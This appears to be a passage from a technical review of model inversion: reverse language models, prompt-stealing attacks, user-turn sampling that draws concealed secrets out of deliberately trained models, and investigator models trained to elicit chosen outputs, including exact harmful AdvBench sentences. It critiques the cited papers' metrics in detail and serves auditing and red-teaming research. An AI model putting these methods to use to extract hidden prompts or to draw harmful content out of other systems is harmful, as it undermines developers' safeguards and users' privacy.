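A reverse model can also score an existing prompt, which helps in choosing between several answers to the same question. TRLM (time-reversed language models) introduced this use in 2024. A forward model writes several answers, the reverse model computes how probable the question is given each answer, and the program picks an answer with a high score. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat replies, this improved results by up to 5% over having the forward model score its own answers.

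Yin and colleagues combine the two directions in their larger reverse model, LEDOM. For a question x, they give each answer y the score

(1 − λ) log p(y|x) + λ log p(x|y)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the backward score. By Bayes' rule, this equals

log p(y|x) − λ log p(y) + λ log p(x)

The last term is the same for every answer, so the backward score penalizes answers that would be likely regardless of the question. With exact probabilities, a forward model could compute the same thing by scoring each answer with and without the question. A separate reverse model adds information only because its errors differ from the forward model's.

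Yin and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems, with 64 candidate answers per problem and a version of LEDOM fine-tuned on mathematical text. Compared with always taking the most likely next token, the method raised the QwenMath model's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.8% on 500 competition problems. On the AIME, a harder competition, accuracy rose from 16.7% to 23.3%, which is only two more problems out of 30. The other baseline picked one of the 64 answers at random. Neither baseline ranked the same 64 answers by forward probability, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from reading backwards, and the TRLM comparison is better evidence of that.

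They also prove that the combined score penalizes wrong answers, but the proof assumes that the question is less probable given a wrong answer than given a right one. That is plausible when the wrong answer ignores part of the question. One of their cases is a problem about a download that has to restart. The forward model's top-ranked solution omitted the restart, and the backward score penalized it. But a wrong answer that mentions every detail of the question and then makes an arithmetic error might score well.

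LEDOM has been tested less as an inverse model. Given a worked solution that multiplies three eggs a day by seven days, it wrote a suitable question about a cat that eats eggs, but Yin and colleagues give only examples of this kind and no recovery rates. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter reverse model scored 39%, compared with 57% for its forward counterpart. The tests gave LEDOM a reversed question and asked for a reversed answer. Read in normal order, the answer comes before the question, which is rare in text. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, LEDOM scored 38%, which is worse than guessing, so the unusual format probably explains part of its gap with the forward model.

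LEDOM also wrote harmful instructions when given a sentence that might follow them. Yin and colleagues conclude that safeguards for forward models do not carry over to reverse ones. The example is weak evidence for this, because they do not describe giving LEDOM any safety training that could have failed.

### PTP and the target's own text

Suhail and colleagues try to invert one particular model by training on text which that model has written. Their main target for this method, previous-token prediction (PTP), is the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba. The method works as follows:

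1. Give the target a single token and let it continue for up to 256 tokens. Do this for each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary.
2. Reverse the tokens of every text.
3. Train a new network on the reversed texts. It has the same design as Qwen3-0.6B but starts from random parameters. Generate fresh texts for each pass through the vocabulary.
4. Take 400 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users shared, and have the target answer them. Fine-tune the network on each prompt and reply, joined together and reversed.
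5. To invert a new reply, feed it to the network backwards and let the network continue into the prompt.

One pass through the vocabulary produces about 38 million tokens, compared with LEDOM's 435 billion, and takes about an hour on a single Nvidia A100 chip. So a reverse model for a small target can be built with little data and compute.

The training text only approximates the target's own distribution. Every token starts the same number of texts, so a rare symbol starts as many as "How" does. The program also samples only from the target's five most likely tokens at each step, so text that needs a less likely token never appears in the main training data. This restriction probably helps with ordinary prompts, but it removes much of the rare behavior that a developer would want to find before release.

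Suhail and colleagues compared PTP with output2prompt and the genetic search from *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (Li and Klabjan, 2024) on 100 other ShareGPT prompts. All columns but the last compare the recovered prompt with the original, and the last compares the target's replies to the two prompts. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps.

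| Method | "Exact match" | Token F1 | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Embedding similarity | BLEU of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTP | 64.8 | 63.6 | 63.1 | 67.0 | 86.1 | 64.9 |
| Output2prompt, general instructions and ShareGPT | 25.4 | 21.0 | 40.6 | 69.9 | 89.4 | 33.6 |
| Output2prompt, general instructions only | 19.7 | 15.5 | 34.3 | 64.3 | 87.7 | 27.9 |
| Reverse prompt engineering | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 11.9 | 65.3 | 14.4 |

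The "exact match" scores exceed token F1 in every row, so they can't be counting identical prompts, for the reason given earlier, although the paper defines them that way. Counting identical prompts in a single test of 100 would also give a whole-number percentage. Output2prompt's token F1 of 21.0 is inconsistent with its ROUGE-L of 69.9, because ROUGE-L counts words shared in the same order, and token F1 should count those words too. Exact match and token F1 probably both compare tokens position by position. One extra word at the start of a prompt would then shift every later token and ruin the score of an otherwise perfect recovery.

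This weakens the paper's claim of "near-exact" reconstruction but doesn't refute it. An identical prompt scores 100 on BLEU, so PTP's average of 63.1 means it recovered at most 63 of the 100 prompts exactly, and the true number is unknown. BLEU doesn't depend on absolute position, so PTP's large lead in BLEU is good evidence that it recovers more of the wording than output2prompt does. The better version of output2prompt is slightly ahead on ROUGE-L and embedding similarity.

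The scores for individual prompts help explain this pattern. Many of PTP's recoveries are nearly perfect, and a smaller group is much worse. In one failure, the user had asked whether it is appropriate to coordinate prices with competitors, and PTP returned a question about a product that is "double-crossing a new venture with a supplier". Sampling the network several times gives different prompts for the same reply, and Suhail and colleagues suggest using this to find many prompts that lead to an unwanted response. In their example, one of seven samples matched the original and the others were loosely related questions about competitors and pricing. Some of those would probably lead to quite different replies.

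The base version of Qwen3-0.6B was harder to invert than the chat version, with a BLEU score of 41 instead of 63. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with output2prompt and Llama 2. Suhail and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to invert, but the two results come from such different target models and methods that they don't support a general rule.

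PTP was much less accurate on replies from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, using an inverse that still had Qwen's design and vocabulary. The "exact match" score fell from 65 to 17 and BLEU from 63 to 17, while embedding similarity fell only from 86 to 84, so the inverse still found the topic but lost most of the wording. Suhail and colleagues attribute the drop to the different vocabularies. That is plausible, but Llama 2 is also more than ten times as large as Qwen and may phrase its replies in ways that reveal less of the prompt. The inverse for Qwen, applied without retraining to replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o, also recovered the meaning better than the wording.

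We would expect these results if PTP had learned to invert Qwen in particular, but they don't establish that it did. Suhail and colleagues' main evidence is that a network trained only on the 400 ShareGPT prompts, without the synthetic text, recovers prompts poorly. But a network that starts from random parameters can't learn English from 400 prompts, so this shows only that it needs more text from some source. They also tried output2prompt with Qwen's design in place of T5, and BLEU fell to 6 or less. That comparison changes both the training text and the direction of prediction, so it can't show which one gives PTP its advantage. A fairer test would train one reverse model on text from Qwen and another on the same amount of ordinary web text, then fine-tune both on the same 400 prompts. If they recovered Qwen's prompts equally well, PTP would have learned to invert language in general.

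## Asking the model itself for the prompt

Training a reverse model takes data and computing time. Someone with access to a capable chat model can skip both by showing it a text and asking which prompt produced it. *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early attack that asks ChatGPT this question. A classifier first predicts whether the hidden prompt assigned a role or contained examples. If it predicts a role, the program adds "Assume you are a" and the role to ChatGPT's guess. If it predicts examples, ChatGPT writes new ones.

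### Reverse prompt engineering

A prompt guessed from one reply tends to include details that appear only in that reply. In a test by Li and Klabjan, the hidden prompt was a request for start-up ideas. From one reply, GPT-3.5 produced a prompt that mentioned customer service, data analytics and cybersecurity, none of which were in the original. When it was given five replies to the same prompt, it left these out and recovered more of the original wording.

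Li and Klabjan's full method, reverse prompt engineering, adds a search:

1. Show GPT-3.5 five replies to the hidden prompt and have it propose five candidate prompts.
2. Run each candidate forward to get a new reply.
3. Compare the new reply with each of the five originals using ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. The candidate's score is halfway between its mean and its highest ROUGE-1.
4. Ask GPT-3.5 how the new reply differs from the originals, and have it revise the candidate accordingly.
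5. Run and score the revised candidates, and let the better ones replace the weakest of the old.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there have been five rounds, then return the best candidate.

The highest score counts separately from the mean because a good prompt may produce a reply that is close to one original and far from the rest. Using only the mean or only the highest score gave worse results. The most successful version without revision ran several candidates forward and chose the best one. The scores are rough because each candidate gets only one new reply, so chance can determine which of two similar prompts scores higher.

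Recovering one prompt takes 230 queries and about 130,000 tokens. Output2prompt needed 1.92 million replies for training but only 64 per prompt after that, so it needs fewer queries in total for more than about 11,000 prompts.

Li and Klabjan report that, on three sets of 100 prompts, their method's average cosine similarity to the original prompts was 6.2% higher than output2prompt's for replies from Llama 2 Chat and 10.9% higher for replies from GPT-3.5. They report no measure of how much wording the recovered prompts share with the originals. Suhail and colleagues later measured this and found the method far behind trained inverses. The similarity scores depend heavily on the embedding model. On one of the three sets, the average was 90.1 with an older OpenAI embedding model and 71.2 with a newer one.

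In one of Li and Klabjan's hardest cases, the hidden prompt was an instruction to act as an artist who uses keyboard characters to draw any object the user names. All five replies were the same drawing of a cat. The method returned a request to generate "the following ASCII art of a cat", followed by the drawing. Li and Klabjan count this as a success compared with output2prompt, which returned gibberish. But the recovered prompt omits the general instruction, and it does well in step 3 because it contains the drawing itself.

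They also applied the method to the lyrics of Taylor Swift's "Cruel Summer" and Metallica's "Master of Puppets". They changed the theme in each recovered prompt, generated new songs and asked volunteers to compare them with songs from a standard template. The volunteers preferred the songs from the recovered prompts in 31 of 42 votes. The method returned useful prompts even though no language model wrote the original songs and there was no prompt to recover.

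### Knowledge of prompts and knowledge of oneself

The song experiment shows that a model can propose a good prompt without any information about how the text was produced. When asked which prompt produced a text, the model generates a likely answer, as it would for any other question. Its training data contained many requests and the texts that fulfilled them, so it can guess that a marketing plan followed a request for one without using its own p(y|x). Suhail and colleagues started their inverse from random parameters for a similar reason. They argue that an inverse with prior knowledge of language could predict prompts from that knowledge instead of inverting the target.

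To tell the two kinds of knowledge apart, one can put the same question to a different model. A single comparison isn't enough, because the other model may simply be a better or worse guesser. The test needs two models, A and B, that each guess the prompts behind both their own replies and the other's. If S(g, t) is the score of guesser g on replies from target t, the advantage from self-knowledge is

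[S(A, A) − S(B, A)] − [S(A, B) − S(B, B)]

Suppose A scores 60 on its own replies and 55 on B's, while B scores 50 on A's replies and 45 on its own. A leads B by 10 points on both sets of replies, so the result is 10 − 10 = 0. A guesses better than B, and A's replies are easier to invert, but neither model gains an extra advantage from working on its own replies. If B had scored 55 on its own replies, the result would be 10 − 0 = 10, which would be evidence of self-knowledge.

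Li and Klabjan ran half of this test. They had GPT-3.5 guess the prompts behind its own replies and Llama 2's, but did not have Llama 2 guess any prompts. GPT-3.5 beat output2prompt by more on its own replies than on Llama 2's. However, output2prompt was trained on Llama 2's replies, so we would expect it to do worse on GPT-3.5's anyway.

The tests by Ye and colleagues suggest that recovering a prompt depends mostly on general knowledge. GPT-4o matched output2prompt on exact recovery even though it had not written the replies, and their own method performed almost as well when another model replaced the target as its decoder.

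Such a test needs a score that is sensitive to wording. Suhail and colleagues' inverse for Qwen scored 81 on Qwen's replies and 82 on GPT-4o's using BERT F1, which measures similarity of meaning, even though exact recovery was much worse on GPT-4o's replies. A test based on similar meaning could therefore miss knowledge of one specific model.

### Sampling the user's turn

Another way to get prompts from a chat model is to have it write the user's part. Chat software puts markers around each message to show whether it comes from the user or the assistant. Normally the model writes only after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Anyone who controls the raw input can end it with the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model will then write a user message.

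Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, usually gives a model little direct practice at predicting user messages. Developers often train only on the assistant's words and use the user's words as context. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this in *AuditBench* when they gave models hidden behaviors. A model's predictions of user messages then come mostly from its earlier training on general text, but post-training can still change them because the same parameters produce both sides of the conversation.

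What the sample means depends on where in the conversation it comes. At the very start, the model writes an opening message, so many samples give a rough version of the prior p(x). After a reply, it writes the *next* message, which is not the prompt that led to the reply. A user who has just read "Bogota" might write "And the capital of Peru?" If the model sees only the reply y, the probability of a next message u is

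p(u|y) = Σₓ p(x|y) p(u|x, y)

This sum includes the posterior p(x|y) but averages over all the prompts. The question about Peru is a clue that the original prompt was about capitals, but the sample doesn't contain that prompt.

In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) tested how well models write the next user message. They gave 11 open models questions from five benchmarks, let each model answer, and then had the same model continue as the user. Another language model judged whether the user message was a genuine follow-up, meaning that it reacted to something specific in the conversation. This judge agreed with human reviewers in 90.5% of cases. The table gives the percentage of genuine follow-ups for school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond), with greedy decoding and with sampling at a temperature of 1.

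| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, sampled | GPQA Diamond, greedy | GPQA Diamond, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 1.0 | 13.7 | 0.5 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 0.0 | 22.0 | 1.5 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 0.8 | 18.0 | 0.5 | 12.1 |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.2 | 15.2 | 1.5 | 35.4 |

The largest Qwen model answered 96.8% of the mathematics problems correctly and the smallest 41.6%, but with greedy decoding both were almost equally bad at writing the user's next message. Sampling made most models better at this, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stayed at 0.1% on the mathematics problems.

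With greedy decoding, the Qwen models repeated the original prompt word for word 78.5% of the time. They only had to copy it from their context, whereas in a real inversion problem the prompt is missing. The gpt-oss models mostly restated the assistant's answer, and GLM-4.7 most often wrote plans for an answer.

Small changes to the assistant's message had large effects on some models. When Shekkizhar and colleagues cut off the end of the answer, genuine follow-ups on the mathematics problems rose from 1% to 55% for GLM-4.7 and from 0% to 24% for gpt-oss-120b, but stayed at zero for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. On an instruction-following test, adding a question such as "What do you think?" raised the rate from 1.3% to 25.7% for gpt-oss-120b but lowered it from 7.7% to 4.7% for the largest Qwen model.

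Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that models rarely write follow-ups because their training data contains few conversations with more than one exchange. They couldn't inspect that data, but they trained the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 5,000 longer conversations. Its follow-up rate on the instruction test rose from 1% to 48%, even though they trained it only on the assistant's messages. Its accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 63% to 40%. Training on one side of a conversation can therefore greatly change how a model writes the other, so a prior taken from the user's turn may reflect the developer's training choices more than the people who use the model.

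### Getting a secret out through the user's turn

User-role sampling has worked better for finding out what a model has learned to conceal. A model trained to keep a secret as the assistant may not keep it when writing as the user. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three kinds of model. One gave hints about a secret word but would not say it. Another followed instructions written in Base64, a simple encoding, but would not decode them for the user. The third answered as if it knew the user's gender but denied knowing it.

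The researchers wrote a question from the user and a refusal from the assistant, such as "I can't reveal it, but I bet you can guess it." They then began the user's next message with "Yes, it's:" and let the model finish it. A smaller model, the auditor, read the result and guessed the secret. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for the secret word and the gender. For the encoded instruction, it gives GPT-4's rating, from 0 to 100, of how close the best of five guesses came to the truth.

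| What the auditor saw | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct question and the model's reply | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| The same, plus an assistant's message that the researchers had begun | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| The same, plus a user's message that the researchers had begun | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

Asking directly for the gender did no better than a random guess, which would be right half the time. Beginning the user's message revealed the gender almost every time. Beginning the *assistant's* message worked nearly as well, so the improvement seems to come mostly from starting a sentence that the secret would complete, rather than from the change of role. The secret word stayed hidden in most cases, which Cywiński and colleagues attribute to training that strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language helped.

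These results depend on careful wording, and Cywiński and colleagues describe the method as highly sensitive to it. For the secret word and the gender, they combined ten assistant messages with ten openings for the user's message, tried all 100 pairs on separate test questions and kept the best. When they wrote the opening of the assistant's message instead, they revealed the gender between 45% and 88% of the time, depending on which of ten similar openings they used. An investigator who doesn't know the secret has no answer to check against and so can't choose the wording this way. Sheshadri and colleagues found that sampling from the user's role helped an automated investigator no more than ordinary chat did, unless a second model supplied varied inputs.

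The secrets were also easier to state than an unknown prompt would be. The gender and the word were each a single fact, and the auditor knew what kind of fact to look for. The encoded instruction was already in the conversation, so the model only had to decode it. None of the three tests involved recovering an input from the output it had caused.

### Learning a link in one direction

A model that answers the request may still be unable to work backwards. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The largest model could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time when the training sentences gave the description first, but never when they gave the name first. In the name-first case, it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Paraphrasing each fact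 30 times did not help, and neither did training on other facts stated in both orders.

In another experiment, they trained some Llama models on instructions of the form "Answer this question with this answer", and others on instructions with the same meaning but the answer first, "Answer with this answer when you see this question". When the models were then asked the questions, accuracy was above 80% for those trained with the question first and below 7% for those trained with the answer first.

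Berglund and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because they didn't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

The reversal curse doesn't apply to information in the context. If a model reads that A is B, it can usually work out that B is A. Someone who asks for the prompt behind a reply puts the reply in the context, so the model can still reason about what kind of request it answers. The model has difficulty with links between a particular prompt and reply that exist only in its parameters. These are often the links a developer most wants to find. Suppose a model has been trained to produce insults after an arbitrary string of words. The training examples put the string first and the insult second, so we shouldn't expect the model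 to name the string when shown the insult.

Later work shows that models can learn both directions if training covers both. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on each text twice, once in normal order and once reversed, with names and other chosen phrases kept intact. The models did much better on reversed questions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) hid parts of each fact during training and had models fill them in. On questions about invented celebrities, a small model that reads in both directions answered 86.4% of reversed questions correctly, and an ordinary forward model, Gemma 3 4B, answered 45% correctly. Without this kind of training, forward models scored near zero.

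Coda-Forno and colleagues then repeated the training but never hid the part that a reversed question asks for. Accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this test. They also found that the models' internal vectors for a fact and its reverse were not close together. A simple classifier could not reliably tell the step from a fact to its reverse apart from the step to another fact. This suggests that the models learned each direction as a separate entry, although the classifier could detect only linear patterns. A backward link therefore seems to require its own training, which helps explain why the inverses in earlier sections needed examples of prompts following replies. Models of the joint distribution over prompts and replies, such as diffusion language models, can be conditioned on the reply directly.

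A model trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to suggest prompts that would lead to bomb-making instructions, even when a tester asks, because the request itself can look harmful. Or it may suggest only mild prompts that would never work. When Sheshadri and colleagues generated conversations showing unwanted behaviors, they used a version of Claude trained only to be helpful. Another model can also suggest the prompts, so that the target only has to score them. Refusals don't prevent scoring, because software can read off the probability of a harmful reply without having the target write it.

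### Correcting the guesses with forward scores

Scoring can turn a weak guesser into a much better inverse. Call the guesser's distribution over prompts q(x|y). It serves as a proposal distribution, the source of candidates for a later check. The method, called sampling–importance resampling, has three steps:

1. Draw many candidate prompts from q(x|y).
2. Give each candidate x the weight w(x) = p(y|x) p(x) / q(x|y).
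3. Draw again from the candidates, choosing each with a probability proportional to its weight.

By Bayes' rule, the numerator is proportional to the posterior. Dividing by q corrects for the guesser producing some prompts more often than others.

Suppose the reply is "Bogota" and the guesser proposes three prompts. The guesser gives by far the highest probability to the question about Colombia's capital, but the target usually answers that question with a full sentence rather than just "Bogota". The table gives p(x) and the weights in millionths.

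| Prompt | q(x\|y) | p(y\|x) | p(x) | Weight | Share after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the capital | 0.80 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.75 | 30% |
| Crossword clue | 0.15 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.33 | 25% |
| Request to repeat the word | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1 | 18 | 45% |

In 1,000 draws, the three prompts appear about 800, 150 and 50 times. Multiplying these counts by the weights gives 600, 500 and 900, which are 30%, 25% and 45% of 2,000. The prompt the guesser produces most often drops from 80% to 30%, and the one it produces least often rises from 5% to 45%, the largest share.

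The correction is less reliable when a few draws carry much of the weight. Here, the request to repeat the word accounts for only 50 of the 1,000 draws but 45% of the total weight, and the sample is only about as informative as 218 draws from the true posterior. With ten draws, there is a 60% chance that this request never appears. The correction would then give the other two prompts about 55% and 45%, although together they should get only 55%.

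Errors in the prior also carry over into the result. If requests to repeat a word were twice as common as the table assumes, their share would rise from 45% to 62%. Sampling or scoring the user's first turn can estimate p(x), but with the weaknesses described above. The method also needs the probability of each guess, which many interfaces don't provide. Reverse prompt engineering cannot use these weights directly, because q(x|y) is hard to compute for a prompt that has been revised several times. It instead ranks candidates by shared words, with no term for the prior.

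Weighting cannot recover a prompt that the guesser never proposes. The example could include a fourth prompt, such as a line of computer code that makes the target print a city name. If its p(y|x)p(x) is two millionths, as much as the other three prompts together, its true posterior probability is 50%. But if q gives it a probability of zero, it never enters the sample, and the method still assigns 30%, 25% and 45% to the other prompts instead of the correct 15%, 12.5% and 22.5%.

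The omission can't be detected from the sample alone. The average weight, which estimates p(y), is two millionths here, while the true value is four millionths. A company that knew from its records how often the target replies "Bogota" could tell that half the probability was missing, but not which prompt accounted for it. Drawing some candidates from another source, such as real user messages or a second model, makes such gaps less likely. The q in the weights must then be the probability of drawing each candidate from the combined sources.

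## Training an inverse to elicit a chosen behavior

Li and colleagues use the target model's scores to train the inverse model to propose better prompts, rather than to weight its guesses afterward. They call the trained inverse an investigator model. It also accepts outputs that the target has never produced. This is useful before release, when a developer may have only a worrying sentence or a description of some behavior to start from.

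In most of the experiments, the target is Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and the investigator is a fine-tuned copy of it. This is close to self-inversion, since the target also scores the prompts its copy writes.

### The objective and its optimum

The investigator q(x|y) reads an output y and writes a prompt x. Training tries to maximize a sum of three terms:

L = E[log p(y|x)] + β₁ E[−log q(x|y)] + β₂ E[log p(x)]

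E is the average over many outputs and over the prompts the investigator generates for them. The first term, the elicitation reward, is high when the prompts make the outputs likely. The second is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, which is high when they vary a lot. The third rewards fluency through the prior p(x), which here is the probability the target assigns to the prompt. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much variety and fluency count.

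When both weights are 1, the three logarithms combine. Since p(y|x)p(x) equals p(x|y)p(y), the objective becomes

L = E[log p(y)] − E[KL(q(x|y) ‖ p(x|y))]

The first part doesn't depend on the investigator. The KL divergence is zero, its minimum, when the two distributions match, so L is highest when the investigator samples from the target's posterior over prompts. This approach, called variational inference, approximates a distribution that is hard to sample from by adjusting another distribution until the two are as close as possible.

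With other weights, the best possible investigator is

q(x|y) ∝ p(y|x)^(1/β₁) × p(x)^(β₂/β₁)

For their main test, Li and colleagues set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1. This raises the probability of the output to the power 1.67 and the prior to the power 0.17, which favors effective prompts and gives almost no weight to how common they are. The worked example at the start had ordinary prompts (A), unusual prompts (B) and odd prompts (C). If each group were a single prompt, the investigator would return C in 99.99% of its samples, although C accounts for 20% of the real occurrences. It would return A, which accounts for 40%, about once in ten million samples. With these weights, the investigator's samples are much closer to the argmax than to the posterior.

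### Three stages of training

Li and colleagues train the investigator in three stages:

1. **Swapped pairs.** They took a million 64-token passages from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and had the target continue each one with greedy decoding. They then fine-tuned the copy to predict the passage from its continuation. The resulting investigator writes prompts on the right topic, but these often fail to bring out the exact output.
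2. **Preference training.** For each of 25,000 other outputs, the investigator proposes five prompts. The program compares them in pairs and labels the prompt with the higher log p(y|x) as the winner. A method called direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the winners more likely and the losers less likely.
3. **Rounds that penalize earlier strategies.** The program goes back to the investigator from stage 1 and repeats the preference training with a different score, log p(y|x) − λ log q_old(x|y). Here q_old is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds, and λ is β₁ − β₂, or 0.5 in this test.

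For a winner x_w and a loser x_l, DPO maximizes

log σ( β log [q(x_w|y) / q_ref(x_w|y)] − β log [q(x_l|y) / q_ref(x_l|y)] )

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and q_ref is the investigator from before the update. The ratios keep the new investigator from drifting too far from the old one. Stage 2 doesn't use any original prompts, so the outputs can be sentences that the target would never normally write.

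The penalty in stage 3 can be large. Suppose a request for repetition gives the output a log probability of −1, and the earlier investigators write that request with a log probability of −10. The request's score is −1 + 5 = 4. A prompt that leads up to the output more naturally might give the output a log probability of −20, but if the earlier investigators almost never write that prompt, with a log probability of −80, its score is −20 + 40 = 20. The new investigator therefore learns the second strategy. Li and colleagues show that these rounds are steps of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 optimization method, applied to the objective L. The final system draws equally from the investigators of all four rounds, counting stage 2 as the first.

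In practice, training only loosely follows the formula for the optimum. DPO uses which of two prompts scored higher, but not by how much. It also keeps the investigator close to an earlier version of itself, whereas the formula assumes it stays close to p(x).

### A test with known prompts

To check the method, Li and colleagues used 4,096 passages that the target generated as greedy continuations of known web text. The investigator could succeed with any prompt that worked at least as well as the original text. The table gives the average log p(y|x), the same average using only the best of several prompts for each passage, and the entropy.

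| Investigator | Average score | Best prompt | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped pairs only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (preference training) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| Mixture of the four rounds | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

Preference training raised the average score but more than halved the entropy. The mixture's average is only slightly better than the plain inverse's from stage 1, because two of its four parts did worse than the plain inverse. Its advantage is in the best-prompt column. Different strategies work for different passages, so a varied set helps someone who can try several prompts and keep the best.

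The scores are probably averages per token, since an entropy below 1 for a whole prompt would mean that the investigator was choosing among only two or three prompts. If so, a score of −0.922 gives a 40-token passage a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. Greedy decoding might still produce the passage, but random sampling almost never would. The results have no row for the original web text, so they don't show how often the investigators matched it.

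### Why training settles on repetition

Preference training often collapsed into the single strategy of putting the output in the prompt and having the target repeat it. Li and colleagues attribute this to transformers' tendency to copy text from their context. The same template works for every output, so an investigator that has learned it gains little from learning other strategies.

The weights in the objective also favor repetition. In the first round, DPO approximates the objective with both weights set to 0.1, which makes the optimum proportional to p(x) × p(y|x)¹⁰. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is a request to repeat some text, and that the text is our output with probability 10⁻²². Suppose also that one prompt in a million is on the right topic, and that each of these produces the output with probability 10⁻¹⁶.

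| Prompts | p(x) | p(y\|x) | Weight in the posterior | Weight when β₁ = β₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to repeat this output | 10⁻²⁶ | 1 | 10⁻²⁶ | 10⁻²⁶ |
| Prompts on the right topic | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻²² | 10⁻¹⁶⁶ |

Only about one in 10,000 samples from the posterior would be a request for repetition, compared with practically all of them when the weights are 0.1. Giving the prior its full weight would discourage these requests without further rounds, but most of the investigator's prompts would then hardly ever produce the output. A developer who wants prompts that work reliably has to penalize repetition separately, as stage 3 does.

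The later rounds found other strategies. For a passage on the red panda's size, weight and place among the mammals, the plain inverse wrote the opening of an article about a zoo's most popular animal. The first-round investigator wrote nearly the whole passage, the second-round one wrote a fact sheet with common names and measurements, and the third-round one began a news report about a genetic study.

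The rounds made less difference when the goal was a particular harmful sentence. AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful text, includes 574 such sentences, and Li and colleagues counted a success when the target produced the sentence exactly under greedy decoding. The plain inverse, this time trained on real users' chats, succeeded in 2.6% of cases. Preference training raised this to 98.8%, and each later round stayed above 95%. But in the paper's printed example, the prompts from all four rounds contain the harmful sentence and a request to repeat it. Entropy rose from 0.107 in the first round to 1.697 in the fourth, while the strategy stayed the same and the wording became partly garbled. Entropy is therefore a poor measure of how many different strategies an investigator has found.

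AdvBench also contains requests that a model should refuse. On 50 of these, the plain inverse succeeded 42% of the time and the first-round investigator 98%. The later rounds succeeded 80% to 88% of the time, but the mixture of all four again reached 98%. These figures probably overstate how well the method would do on unfamiliar material, because Li and colleagues generated the 5,000 training examples by showing a model items from the test set and asking for more like them.

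An investigator built from Llama-3.2 1B, which has an eighth as many parameters as the target, did almost as well. It elicited all of the harmful sentences and 84% of the replies to harmful requests, so an investigator doesn't have to be a copy of its target. The comparison is weaker evidence about unrelated models, because both models come from the Llama family and the winning strategy for the harmful sentences requires knowing only that the target can copy.

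Prompts that Li and colleagues had optimized for the 8-billion-parameter model also worked on a much larger Llama model in most cases, and on OpenAI and Anthropic models of the time in a minority of cases. Most of the transfer to the OpenAI and Anthropic models disappeared when Li and colleagues replaced the real chats in stage 1 with synthetic ones. Real chats include users' attempts to get around safety training, so the investigator may have learned some of its more general methods from those attempts.

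### From a described behavior to a prompt

A developer usually worries about a kind of behavior rather than one exact sentence. Li and colleagues describe a behavior with a question about the reply, paired with the answer they want. For example, the question might be whether the reply supports the claim that matadors wave red capes because the color angers bulls. A second language model, the verifier, reads the reply and estimates the probability of the wanted answer.

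Their first idea was to train the investigator to go straight from the description to a prompt, with the verifier's estimate as the reward. This did no better than supervised training alone. What worked was to split the task into two steps:

1. One model reads the description and writes a reply that would fit it. Li and colleagues trained it on ordinary replies for which GPT-4o mini had written questions, then used preference training to raise the verifier's score.
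2. The investigator for exact strings, after further preference training on the replies from step 1, writes a prompt for the reply.

On descriptions drawn from ordinary chats, the two-step version averaged a verifier score of −0.70, compared with −1.13 for the direct version and −0.77 for the original prompts.

The split has a simple justification in terms of probability. If d is the description and it concerns only the reply, then

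p(x|d) = Σ_y p(x|y) × p(y|d)

so sampling a reply and then a prompt for it gives the right distribution over prompts. However, p(y|d) has to be the distribution of fitting replies that the *target* gives. If the first model writes a reply that suits the description perfectly but that the target would never write, the second model has no good prompt to find.

Li and colleagues tested the method on two sets of behaviors. The first consists of 3,600 false claims from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the method succeeds if the target supports the claim. For the second, they had GPT-4o extract 3,804 descriptions of abnormal behavior from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, and looked for prompts that would make the target's reply fit the description. The table gives the percentage of behaviors they elicited with 25 sampled prompts.

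| Investigator | Hallucinations | Aberrant behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 81.7 | 75.5 |
| Round 1 (preference training) | 83.7 | 80.6 |
| Round 2 | 84.9 | 80.5 |
| Round 3 | 84.4 | 80.9 |
| Mixture | 85.2 | 80.7 |

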